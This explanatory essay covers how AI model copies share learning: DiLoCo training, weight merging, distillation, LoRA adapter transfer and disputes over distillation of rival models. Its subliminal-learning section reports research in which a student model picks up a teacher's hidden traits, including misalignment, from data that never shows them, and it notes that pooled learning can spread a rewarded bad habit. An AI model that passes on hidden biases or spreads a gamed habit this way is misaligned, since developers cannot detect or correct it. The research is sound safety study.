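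When copies wait several steps before averaging, they stop working from the same weights. After the first step, each calculates its next change from a slightly different position, so H separate steps followed by an average aren't the same as H steps on the combined data. Suppose copy 1's error is (w − 2)² and copy 2's is 4(w + 1)². Averaging at every step leads to w = −0.4, where the total error is 7.2. If each copy instead trains alone to its own best value, they reach 2 and −1, which average to 0.5, where the total error is 11.25. This result is worse because the average counts both copies equally, although copy 2's error depends much more on w. More rounds don't help, because each copy returns to its own best value every time.

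Real DiLoCo runs stop long before that point, and their copies usually train on similar data. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reviews earlier work in which the method trained models of up to 10 billion weights with up to 500 times less communication, and matched standard training at predicting text when it used up to eight copies. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) argues that communicating less makes the combined update worse, but also cites evidence that DiLoCo can equal or beat standard training on the same computing budget. Good settings can apparently make up for the loss, at least with a handful of copies.

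Later work varies how often the copies synchronize and how closely they must match. *AutoLoCo* (2026) adjusts the interval between exchanges during training and communicates 27% less often than DiLoCo in pretraining and 24.6% less often in fine-tuning, while preserving performance. The paper leaves longer intervals to future work. In ordinary DiLoCo, each exchange removes all differences between the copies. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets small differences remain, so that the copies don't all have to wait for a complete exchange.

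Google's Decoupled DiLoCo removes most of the waiting. Each group of chips trains its own copy at its own speed and sends pieces of its weights to a central program. Once a minimum number of groups have sent theirs, the program combines what has arrived, gives more influence to groups that have processed more text, and sends back new weights. If a group breaks down, the others continue, and when it returns, it receives the updates it missed.

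This matters most in very large systems. If each chip fails once a year on average, a system of 2.4 million chips has a failure about every 13 seconds. In the team's simulation of such a system, a single synchronised group did useful work 40% of the time, even though it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. With 16 separate groups, the figure was 86%. The team reports that its models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones, but it trained them on thousands of chips and only simulated the system with millions.

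### Merging copies that have learned apart

The firm might also want to give a hundred copies different jobs, let each one train for a year and then combine them into one model that can do all the jobs. The copies started with the same weights, so they are easier to combine than networks that never shared a starting point. But a year of separate training can move their weights far apart and make them harder to combine.

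Averaging the weights of two copies of a network can fail if the copies have moved far apart. Suppose a network multiplies its input by u and then by v, both weights start at 1, and a new rule requires it to multiply by 4. One copy may learn the rule by setting u to 4, and another by setting v to 4, depending on what else they learned. Both copies are right, but their average has u = v = 2.5 and multiplies by 6.25. If they had been averaged after a small step, when one had u = 1.1 and the other had v = 1.1, the result would have multiplied by 1.1025 instead of 1.1. Frequent averaging therefore corrects differences between copies while they are still too small to do harm.

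Averaging the copies' weights once also dilutes what each copy learned. If only one copy in a hundred changed a certain weight, the merged model gets a hundredth of that change. Training in step dilutes each update too, but later steps keep reducing the error that remains. After a one-off merge, that error shrinks only if the developer trains the merged model further.

The DiLoCo experiments provide little evidence about combining a year-old tax agent with a year-old legal agent, because DiLoCo's copies share one training goal and return to common weights throughout the run. A safer method is to collect the records of all the agents' work and train one model on them, much as Cursor does with its users' sessions. The developer has to pay for that training and needs access to the records, but doesn't have to rely on the average of two very different sets of weights working well.

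### Would pooled learning amount to superintelligence?

In his conversation with Sutskever, Patel imagined copies of one model learning every job in the economy at the same time and "amalgamating their learnings". He argued that, because people can't merge their minds, the result would be functionally superintelligent even if the AI never improved its own software. In an earlier essay, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he predicted that this might cause an intelligence explosion without further progress in algorithms. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he expected that within a decade or two there would be billions of humanlike minds that can copy themselves and merge what they learn.

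Patel's argument explicitly assumes that copies learn on the job as well as people do. Copies that can't turn a year of work into lasting skill have little to share, however fast their connection. Patel doesn't claim that current models meet this condition, and the results on continual learning support his caution.

The company also has to get a copy into every job and get permission to learn from the work. A hospital may refuse to let patient records leave the building. Federated learning, from which DiLoCo descends, was designed for data that can't be collected in one place. It sends weight updates instead of records, but the updates can still reveal something about the records, so the hospital might refuse to share those too. For jobs such as plumbing, the copy would also need a body. Sutskever told Patel that the argument that one company could have a copy learn each job was valid, but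 he had a strong intuition that companies would specialise instead.

Merging the results is the weakest technical step. Training the copies in step works well when they share a goal, but learning thousands of different jobs in one set of weights may make the system worse at some of them. Training on the copies' pooled records would avoid merging weights that have drifted far apart, but it wouldn't rule out negative transfer or forgetting. Patel could reply that the merged system needn't be a single set of weights. A common base model with separate adapters and notes for each job would lose some of the benefit of combining knowledge, but a customer might not notice the difference.

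If all this worked, the system would have more skills than any person. Whether that makes it superintelligent depends partly on what the word means. A model could do every job as well as an ordinary professional and still be no better than the best surgeon at surgery. The economy already contains all those skills, but they are divided among people who have to communicate by talking, at a rate Hinton puts at 10 bits a second.

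Pooling could also improve performance within each job. If a complication occurs in one tax return out of 5,000, an office that prepares 500 returns a year sees it about once a decade. A thousand such offices see it about 100 times a year, enough for a shared model to become experienced with it. The other 499,900 returns would mostly repeat what the model had already learned, so a year of work from a thousand offices would teach it far less than a thousand times as much as a year of work from one.

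Hinton gives another reason to expect that an agent trained in many jobs would gain more than the separate skills for each. In the interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he recalled asking GPT-4, without web access, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. Its answer was that both are chain reactions, on very different scales of time and energy. He thinks a network has to find such analogies to fit thousands of times more knowledge than a person has into about a hundredth as many connections. One good answer is weak evidence, since the comparison may have appeared in the training text. His general idea is plausible, but the mixed results on transfer suggest that an agent trained in many fields won't always use what those fields have in common.

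Patel's argument is strongest as a claim about scale. Once a system can learn a job reliably and keep the skill, copying the system would spread that skill much faster than any human profession can train new members. The argument doesn't show that such a system is close, or that one model could hold everything its copies learned.

### Diminishing returns from identical copies

For routine work, ten copies of the tax agent can prepare about ten times as many returns as one. Extra copies are likely to add less in research. When Patel asked Sutskever what a company would gain from copies of him, Sutskever said there would definitely be diminishing returns, because the company would want people who think differently.

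Checking work has the same difficulty. Suppose one copy misses 40% of the errors in finished returns. If three copies missed errors independently, together they would miss only about 6%. But if 30% of the errors come from rules the model learned wrongly, no copy can recognise those. If each copy independently catches six in seven of the rest, two copies together miss 31.4% of all errors, three miss 30.2%, and a thousand still miss 30%.

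Shared faults also affect more clients. A thousand copies may all misread the same clause in the same week, whereas a thousand accountants will make different mistakes. The firm can at least correct the fault once and send the new weights to every office. If a bad habit earns rewards in a few offices, pooled learning can also spread it to all of them.

Using another company's model may help less than a firm expects. Patel finds models from different companies strikingly similar, which Sutskever attributes to pretraining on the same data. Sutskever says differences begin to appear in RL and later training. He adds that competition between agents could encourage more differences, because an agent that sees others trying one approach has a reason to try another. Patel doubts that making a model's choices more random would help, because it tends to produce gibberish.

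Copies that spend a year in different jobs might develop some of this variety, but merging them would remove it. A firm that wants both variety and pooled learning could send the merged weights to the offices that prepare returns and keep a few separately trained agents to check the returns.

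## Teaching one network from another's output

Copying a weight file helps only if the second machine can run the same network. If the firm wants its tax agent on staff laptops, which have room for 8 billion weights but not for a trillion, it has to use distillation, with the old agent as the teacher and a smaller network as the student. (Hinton's analog machines would have to pass on their skills in much the same way.)

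The firm first collects prompts, such as sets of company accounts, and has the teacher prepare a return from each. It may throw out returns that fail a check. The student is then given the same accounts and predicts the teacher's return one token at a time. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring these predictions closer to the teacher's return, while the teacher's weights stay fixed.

### Matching probabilities

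Suppose the next token is the expense category for a laptop repair kit. The teacher gives "equipment" a probability of 0.7, "supplies" 0.2 and "repairs" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A common training loss is the KL divergence, the same measure that researchers use for how far training moves a model from its original behaviour:

KL(teacher‖student) = 0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2)
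= 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085 nats.

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Training reduces it by changing the student's score for each token in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's. Here that difference is +0.2 for "equipment" and −0.1 for each of the other tokens.

If the student were trained only on the teacher's top answer, the pushes would be +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, and they would continue until the student gave equipment a probability of 1. It would learn the right category, but not that the case is doubtful or that supplies is more likely than repairs. An agent has to identify doubtful cases to refer them to a person.

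A student can learn the teacher's probabilities from a large collection of texts if the teacher samples each token according to those probabilities. For example, if the teacher gives "equipment" a 70% probability at some point in an invoice, about 70% of the invoices it samples from that point will say "equipment". But each text shows only one choice at each point, so the student needs many more texts than if it saw the probabilities directly.

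### A digit the student never saw

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They pointed out that a good image classifier might give a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being a carrot. The ratio between these probabilities shows which classes the classifier treats as similar, and learning it helps a student network classify pictures it hasn't seen.

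Probabilities that small barely affect the loss, so the researchers softened them with a setting called temperature. A temperature of T means raising each probability to the power 1/T, then rescaling them all to add up to 1. A network might assign a handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. If 2, 3 and 7 were the only options, a temperature of 20 would turn their probabilities into about 54%, 27% and 19%, which are large enough to learn from.

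On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large teacher network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when it trained alone and 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's softened probabilities. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, because the small network that trained alone did so without the usual protections against memorising its examples.

In another test, Hinton and his co-authors removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised most of the 3s in the test, but it generally gave the answer "3" too low a probability. After the researchers raised the one number that controlled this tendency, it got 98.6% of the 3s right. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when shown other digits. A tax student might learn something about mergers from a teacher's probabilities in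 the same way, even if none of the returns involved a merger. However, the researchers used the test itself to choose their correction, and a merger is much more complicated than a digit.

A language model's vocabulary can exceed 100,000 tokens, so comparing the teacher's and student's full distributions over a long text takes a lot of memory. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), many developers compare only the probability of the token the student chose, or of the few tokens to which it assigned the highest probabilities. A customer who receives only text from a provider cannot see the teacher's distribution at all.

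### The models distilled from R1

A network can still learn a great deal from another's text alone. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a reasoning model, R1, along with smaller models distilled from it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training set of about 800,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion in all. About 600,000 of the examples contained worked reasoning. For these, DeepSeek generated several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones.

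Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports that 7- and 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 models scored 55.5% and 69.7% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, after training on 800,000 prompts from R1. R1 itself scored 79.8%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), which also reports that the distilled models did better than small models trained with the same RL as R1. A later 8-billion-weight student, which had a better starting point and was distilled from a stronger, updated R1, scored 86%, higher than the original R1.

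### Learning from the student's own attempts

A teacher's texts contain only the situations the teacher gets into. If the teacher never enters a loan repayment as an expense, none of its tax returns shows how to notice and undo that mistake. When the student makes the mistake, it bases later figures on a wrong one and has had no practice at recovering. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose positions a beginner rarely reaches. Reinforcement learning is more like playing without a coach, since the student gets into its own positions but finds out only whether it won.

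In on-policy distillation, as in self-distillation, the student writes the output and the teacher grades each token by the probability it assigns to that token, but the teacher is a separate model. In one of the laboratory's examples, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from what the student had already written.

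This feedback can save a lot of computing. In *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team started from a model with 8 billion weights that had already trained on teachers' texts and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. RL raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip). On-policy distillation, applied to the same starting model, reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, not counting the teacher's training. With 64 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 90.0% of the problems. RL didn't change that figure, while distillation raised it to 93.3%, or one more problem out of 30.

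Thinking Machines Lab raised a similar model from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. It estimates that reaching 70% by training only on teachers' texts would take about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computing, depending on whether the texts already exist. The company extrapolated that estimate from a trend measured on 400,000 prompts, and it sells a service for this kind of training.

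### What each method leaves out

On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse divergence, KL(student‖teacher), which gives more weight to what the student already does. Suppose the teacher reconciles half of its ledgers by one method and half by another, while the student uses the first method 98% of the time. KL(teacher‖student) is about 1.27, but KL(student‖teacher) is only about 0.60. The student's attempts also contain the second method only 2% of the time, so the teacher can rarely reward it. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also notes that the student incurs little direct penalty for omitting teacher behaviour it never explores.

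A student that has never seen country B's forms therefore needs to train on some of the teacher's texts before grading can help much. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training small models in this order, first on teachers' outputs to establish basic reasoning and then on the students' own responses.

It is less clear that the student's own attempts cause the improvement. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) distilled Llama models with 8 billion weights into models with 1 billion, using medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. They separately varied which model wrote the training texts, the direction of the divergence and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's attempts and 73% with the teacher's texts. Training with KL(teacher‖student) gave 71% to 73% in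 every combination, while the reverse divergence gave 35% to 72%.

The learning rate also affected forgetting more than the source of the texts did. At the lower rate, average scores on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points, and at the higher rate they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. This weakens the earlier evidence that training on a model's own outputs protects its old skills, at least for distillation, because lowering the learning rate protected them far more. Training on the student's own attempts did help on harder versions of the arithmetic task, but that advantage didn't reliably last through later RL.

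The difference in what each student received helps reconcile these results with the large savings that Thinking Machines Lab reported. Piskorz and colleagues gave both kinds of student the teacher's full probabilities, whereas the lab's student at first learned only from texts written by a different model. A firm with full access to its teacher may therefore do nearly as well with ready-made texts, which it can reuse for the next student.

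### Several teachers, one student

Distillation can also combine separately trained agents without averaging their weights. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained specialists for different domains by fine-tuning and RL, then used on-policy distillation to train the final model from them. This replaced the mixed-task RL stage used for its previous model. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that DeepSeek compared probabilities over the whole vocabulary because estimates from single tokens can make training noisy and unstable. The survey suggests that discarding the probabilities of other tokens may do more harm when one student has many teachers.

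The tax firm could use the same approach to train a new model from agents that have spent a year in different offices. Each agent would grade the new model's attempts at the kind of work that agent does. The new model still has to hold everything in one set of weights, so one task can interfere with another.

### Skill or style?

A student model can pick up its teacher's style without matching its ability. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models trained on the outputs of systems such as ChatGPT. Imitation improved their style, persona and ability to follow instructions, but did much less for factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Paid raters had trouble telling the imitations from the originals, despite clear differences in ability. The paper concluded that companies with strong base models had an advantage that imitation couldn't easily remove.

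The R1 results show that this isn't a general limit on distillation. A competition math problem has one correct answer, so a student can't get it right by sounding confident. Unlike ordinary chatbot answers, DeepSeek's examples showed thousands of tokens of working, and the company had removed the reasoning that led to wrong answers. Better base models probably helped too, since a student can follow a worked solution only if it can already do most of the steps. No experiment here separates these causes, but together they suggest that the 2023 result reflects weak students and short answers more than a limit of imitation itself.

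Facts may be harder to pass on than methods. Before any distillation, DeepSeek's two V4 base models, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion weights, scored 90.8% and 92.6% on school mathematics, but 30.1% and 55.2% on short factual questions. These scores suggest that a small network can learn to reason through a simple problem nearly as well as a large one, but can store fewer facts. A laptop version of the tax agent might learn to check a return but still need to look up the tax rates.

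Students also continue to pick up habits that don't matter to the task. Piskorz and colleagues found that training on the student's own attempts with the reverse divergence reduced this copying of the teacher's style. To find out what its student has learned, the firm should have a reviewer check the figures on unfamiliar and difficult returns and give no credit for a well-written covering letter.

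### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can also acquire a trait that doesn't appear in its training data, and called this subliminal learning. In the design that Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, researchers instruct a teacher to love owls, then ask it to continue short lists of numbers. They keep only the answers that consist entirely of numbers in the requested format. They then train a student that starts from the same base model on those answers, without showing it the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

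The trait can also be harmful. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) notes that other researchers have used this method to transfer misalignment (tendencies to behave in ways the developer doesn't want) from teacher to student.

A simple calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose the teacher has the student's original weights plus a small change, δ, that gives it the preference. Let g be the direction in weight space that most increases the model's output on a number prompt. Because of δ, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about g · δ. A training step of size η to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by about η(g · δ)g. The overlap between this movement and δ is

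η(g · δ)²,

which can't be negative. So when the student learns to match the numbers, it also moves towards the teacher's other changes, or at least not away from them. In a network with different starting weights, the change that produces the same numbers may have nothing to do with owls. (An instruction doesn't alter the teacher's weights, but some researchers think it acts inside the network much like a small change of this kind.)

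*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that the effect is far stronger when teacher and student share a base model, but doesn't strictly require it, as Cloud and colleagues had concluded. The study compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When the teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of the students gave the teacher's favored animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. When the models came from two different families, they were 14% and 2.5 points.

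Part of the signal was in how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies, one family of models still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, although another acquired only 5% to 36%. The preference also passed through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text itself. Leaving animal names out of the comparison greatly reduced the effect, but did not eliminate it when teacher and student were the same model.

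Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that it depends on LoRA, the usual kind of adapter, and disappears when training can change all the weights. They also found it sensitive to context. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

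Feng and colleagues repeated the adapter experiments with a learning rate suited to each adapter size. The smallest adapters transferred the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change. But larger adapters also acquired the preference when the researchers penalised large changes to their weights or gave them more data. The effect therefore seems to come from limiting how freely the student can fit its data, rather than from adapters themselves. Developers often limit changes to protect a model's existing behaviour, which can make this problem worse.

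The tax firm therefore can't be sure that a student is free of its teacher's biases just by reading the teacher's returns. If an old agent has learned to favour one software supplier, a new agent built on the same base model might acquire that preference by training on returns that never mention the supplier. The firm should test the student directly, with the same standing instructions it will have at work. Using a teacher from an unrelated model family reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

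### Who may train on a model's outputs

A company can distil its own models freely, and large developers routinely do so to offer cheaper versions. Whether it can distil someone else's model depends on the owner's terms. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* explains that AI laboratories sometimes let outside developers use distillation to build products that don't compete with theirs, but object when a rival uses it to reproduce the model.

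Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through over 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and breaching its terms. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a February 2026 letter to a US congressional committee. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about distillation attempts through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

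In September, the US government made the accusation too. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused, and claims that distillation is the core of their development strategy. China has rejected the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

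The accusers have commercial or national interests, and outsiders can't easily tell how much distillation contributed to the accused companies' models. Sixteen million exchanges would be about 20 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's R1 training set, enough to teach a student model a great deal, but the count doesn't show how many were used for training. The US agencies say DeepSeek used American models to train R1, whereas DeepSeek's paper describes reasoning examples generated by an earlier version of R1. Both could be true, because DeepSeek also reused training data from one of its older models.

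Computer Weekly points out that many people accuse the American companies making this complaint of training on other people's work without permission. The companies also raise a safety concern that doesn't depend on who owns the outputs: a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards against, for example, helping someone make a biological weapon.

The tax firm's position is simpler. It can use its own agent as a teacher, subject to the base model's licence. If it wants a commercial provider's model to write the practice returns, it should first check the provider's terms, especially if it plans to sell the resulting agent to other firms.

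## Moving a single skill between networks as weights

Distillation requires a new training run for every student. The firm would save a lot of work if it could store its agent's skill in country B's taxes as a small file of weights and add that file to whatever model it uses next. Developers routinely do this between copies of one base model, but it works poorly or not at all between models with separate training histories.

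### What an adapter contains

A layer of a neural network holds its weights in tables called matrices. If a layer takes in 4,096 numbers and puts out 4,096, its matrix W has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W:

W′ = W + BA.

At rank 8, A turns the 4,096 incoming numbers into 8, and B turns those 8 into 4,096 corrections to the layer's output. Together, A and B have 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many as W.

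Each of the eight channels pairs a pattern in the input with a change to the output. One channel might respond to entertainment expenses and push the output towards "not deductible", although a real network usually spreads a rule over several channels and layers. The product BA has 16.8 million entries, the same number as W, but it can only express combinations of eight such pairs. This is one reason adapters suit small changes of skill better than large ones.

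Training usually starts with B at zero, so a new adapter does not change the model's output. After training, the developer can keep A and B as a separate file, or compute W + BA once and run the model at its original speed.

The file is of little use without the base model it was trained on. Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GRAFT* that an adapter's effect depends on the numbers a layer receives, which come from the earlier layers of the base model. In another model, the adapter receives different numbers and makes a different correction from the one it learned. A firm that needs an adapter for each of ten countries on two base models therefore normally trains twenty.

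### Adding and merging task vectors

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning on a task:

τ = θ(after) − θ(before).

An adapter stores a task vector compactly, because BA is exactly the change to W. If two task vectors come from the same base model, a developer can add both to it, giving θ(base) + τ_A + τ_B, and hope the resulting model has both skills. The addition takes seconds and needs no training data.

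Whether adding task vectors works depends on how the skills share weights. In the earlier two-weight network, task A needs u = 2 and ignores v, while task B needs u + v = −1. If the base model has u = v = 0, fine-tuning on A produces the task vector (2, 0). Fine-tuning on B changes both weights equally and produces (−0.5, −0.5). Adding both vectors to the base model gives u = 1.5 and v = −0.5. The error on A is then a tolerable 0.25, but the error on B is 4, which is worse than the base model's error of 1.

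Adding the task vectors can't produce the setting that satisfies both tasks, u = 2 and v = −3, because neither vector contains information about the other task. If B had depended only on v, the two vectors would have changed different weights, and their sum would have satisfied both tasks exactly. Related skills, such as two countries' tax codes, are less likely to use separate weights.

*Task-Aware LoRA Adapter Composition via Similarity Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Adsul, Devarangadi and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of reducing this interference. One of them, TIES, drops the smallest changes and then, for each weight, keeps only the remaining changes whose sign agrees with the majority. If three adapters change a weight by +0.3, +0.2 and −0.4, a plain average gives +0.03, so the changes nearly cancel out. TIES discards the −0.4 and gives +0.17. This preserves what the first two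 adapters have in common, but the third may have needed its change.

Even plain averaging is complicated, because an adapter's change to the weights is the product of two factors, B and A. Suppose one adapter has B = 2 and A = 1, for a change of 2, and another has B = 1 and A = −3, for a change of −3. The average change is −0.5. But the study's "linear" method combines the Bs and As separately and then multiplies them, which gives ½ × (2 + 1) × (1 − 3) = −3. The extra −2.5 comes from multiplying each adapter's B by the other's A, which were not trained together. Stacking the adapters side by side avoids this, but the rank of the result is the sum of their ranks.

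Adsul and colleagues trained adapters for a small Llama model on 22 datasets. For each new question, their system found the 100 most similar training examples and merged the adapters, weighting each by the share of those examples that came from its task. One merged adapter was 60% an adapter for common-sense questions and 40% a blend of three others. Linear merging scored 71% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and 78% on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The adapters trained for those two tests scored only 46% and 52%. Both tests offer two possible answers, so those scores are about what guessing would get. Merging therefore beat adapters that had failed to learn their tasks, and the comparison doesn't show how it would do against good ones.

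### Two networks that do the same thing differently

Adding task vectors assumes that a weight in a given position does the same job in both models. That generally isn't true of separately trained models, even if they have the same design and behave identically.

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show why. The function relu(z) returns z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The first network computes

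f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x),

which equals x. If x is 3, the first unit outputs 3 and the second outputs 0. If x is −3, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 3, which the network subtracts. A second network has the same two units in the opposite order, so it also returns x for every input.

| | Weight into unit 1 | Weight into unit 2 | Weight out of unit 1 | Weight out of unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
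| First network | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Second network | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging two perfect networks produces one that outputs zero for every input.

Task vectors fail for the same reason. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the first network to double positive numbers and leave negative ones alone. This only requires raising the weight out of unit 1 from 1 to 2. Adding the same +1 to the second network raises its weight out of unit 1 from −1 to 0. That network now returns 3 for an input of 3, although it should return 6, and 0 for an input of −3, which it used to return unchanged.

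Two units can be ordered in only two ways, so a developer could try both, but a layer of 4,096 units has 4,096! possible orders, a number with about 13,000 digits. The weights can also differ in scale without changing the function, since doubling the weight into a unit can be offset by halving the weight out of it. Networks trained on different data may also divide the work differently among their units, in which case no reordering makes them match exactly.

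### Translating an adapter for another base model

Developers often replace their base models, and each replacement can make a library of adapters useless. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to move an adapter to the new model.

Trans-LoRA uses distillation, so it doesn't need to match weights between models. As Dinh and colleagues describe it, the old model and its adapter act as the teacher. The method generates training data for the task from a few seed examples, filters out examples that don't resemble real ones, and trains a new adapter for the new model on the rest. In *Cross-LoRA*, Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this works across model families, but note that it takes about as long as training the original adapter and that the generated data may not represent the original data well. Trans-LoRA's main benefit is that the firm doesn't have to keep its clients'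 records.

Other methods try to translate the weights themselves. Singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix W as UΣVᵀ, where V contains input directions, U contains the corresponding output directions, and Σ lists how strongly W amplifies each input direction, from strongest to weakest. If two models' matrices have similar directions, a change to one can be expressed in terms of the other.

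LoRA-X relies on this. Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025) write in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* that it trains only the strengths, so the adapter stays within the base model's directions and is easy to project onto another model's. The firm would have to plan ahead, because LoRA-X can't move an adapter trained in the ordinary way. The group's later method, ProLoRA, can move an ordinary adapter by splitting it into the part within the old model's directions and the part outside them, then projecting each part onto its counterpart in the new model.

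The team tested ProLoRA on adapters that teach an image generator to draw a particular object, such as somebody's dog, moving them from Stable Diffusion XL to SSD-1B, a smaller model distilled from it. On one measure of image similarity, SSD-1B scored 0.352 without an adapter and 0.539 with one trained for it. ProLoRA's translated adapter scored 0.501 without any training, which is 80% of the trained adapter's improvement. Copying the old adapter unchanged into the most similar layers scored 0.475, or 66% of the improvement. On a measure of how well the pictures matched the written request, the plain copy scored higher than the adapter trained for SSD-1B. Most of the success therefore seems to come from SSD-1B's close resemblance to Stable Diffusion XL, with a smaller contribution from the translation.

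Cross-LoRA attempts something harder, which is to move adapters between language models from different companies. It finds the strongest few hundred directions in each model's matrices, fits a transformation that takes the old model's directions to the new one's, and projects the adapter accordingly. This takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. Xia and colleagues tried it on four models and four tests of knowledge and common sense. These are the accuracies, in percent, on two of the tests:

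| Model | ARC-Challenge: no adapter | Transferred | Retrained | HellaSwag: no adapter | Transferred | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 68.4 | 70.7 | 70.8 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 60.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 71.4 | 75.2 | 73.6 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 60.4 | 60.3 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 49.8 | 50.0 | 51.8 |

The paper reports that transferred adapters came close to retrained ones, with an average relative gain of 0.85% for transfer and 0.98% for retraining. But the sixteen results it lists average about 0.67% for transfer and 1.32% for retraining, so transfer achieved about half the gain. Two results, LLaMA and Gemma on ARC-Challenge, account for 80% of the total gain from transfer. The other fourteen average 0.15%, and in four of them accuracy didn't change. Retraining helped most on HellaSwag with LLaMA, where the transferred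 adapter had almost no effect.

An adapter that has no effect will look harmless in a comparison like this, especially when retraining also adds little. Cross-LoRA's fit between two models' directions also can't show that the models have anything in common. The fit is always perfect, because any set of perpendicular directions can be turned into any other set of the same size. It pairs the strongest direction in one model with the strongest in the other, whether or not the two do the same job.

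### What one model makes of another's adapter

Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, tested what happens when a model receives an adapter made for another. They used seven versions of CLIP, a model that connects images with text. The versions had the same design but different training data. The researchers trained a separate adapter for each version on each of eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs or types of land in satellite pictures. For each task, they then added the seven adapters together and gave every version the same sum.

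The models averaged 59.85% accuracy without an adapter, 90.34% with their own adapters, and 90.06% with the sum of all seven adapters. Each model apparently used its own part of the sum and was hardly affected by the other six. The team confirmed this by leaving the tested model's own adapter out of the sum. Accuracy fell to 59.91%, so the other six adapters added only 0.06 points over no adapter, even though they were trained on the same task.

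This method packages adapters more than it transfers skill, since somebody still has to train an adapter for every model. The sum of the seven adapters, which the method stores as full matrices, also takes more space than the separate adapters, with 14.2 million numbers compared to about 4.1 million. The advantage is that a user can apply one file without knowing which of the seven models is running.

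Watanabe and colleagues compared the directions of the adapters' changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. When they trained the same model twice on the same task, starting the adapter from different random numbers, the similarity was 0.424. Between different models trained on the same task, it averaged 0.0013, meaning the changes were almost perpendicular.

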